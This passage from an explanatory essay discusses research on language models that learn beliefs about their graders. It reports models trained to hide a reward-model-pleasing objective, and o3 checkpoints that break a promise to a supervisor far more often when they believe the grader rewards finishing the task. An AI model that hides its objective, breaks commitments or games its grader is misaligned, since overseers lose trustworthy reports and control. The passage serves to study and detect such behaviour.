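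Finding the cause would require comparing four versions of the model, trained with the documents alone, with DPO alone, with both, and with neither. If this account is right, DPO without the documents should not increase the five untrained habits. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model after each stage but report no run with DPO alone. They found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents, which suggests a common mechanism. But this evidence is weak, because the same feature responds mainly to technical text in the original Llama.

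Questioning the model would not have settled it either. After the model was trained further to hide its objective, automated attempts to make it mention reward models almost always failed.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

The invented documents changed what the model treated as true about reward models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to measure how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training.

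They trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The contrast matters because a model told only that graders like something might infer that its developers like it too. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish a coding task.

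| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on which documents it had learned from. On tests of neutral coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. Preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less. The method also gave the right answer on short Python tasks for three models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party.

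A policy like this complicates the complete experiment. If a corrected reward model makes the policy stop agreeing with false beliefs, the policy may have lost the habit, or it may have learned that the new grader penalizes it. These possibilities would lead to different behavior only when the policy believed its grader rewarded something else. A developer could test this by training copies of the finished policy on documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measuring how often each copy agrees with false beliefs. If the rate depends on the documents, the reward model's actual scores are not enough to explain the trait.

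Højmark and colleagues studied coding and honesty in a single training run, so it is unknown how much flattery or wordiness in released chatbots depends on such beliefs.
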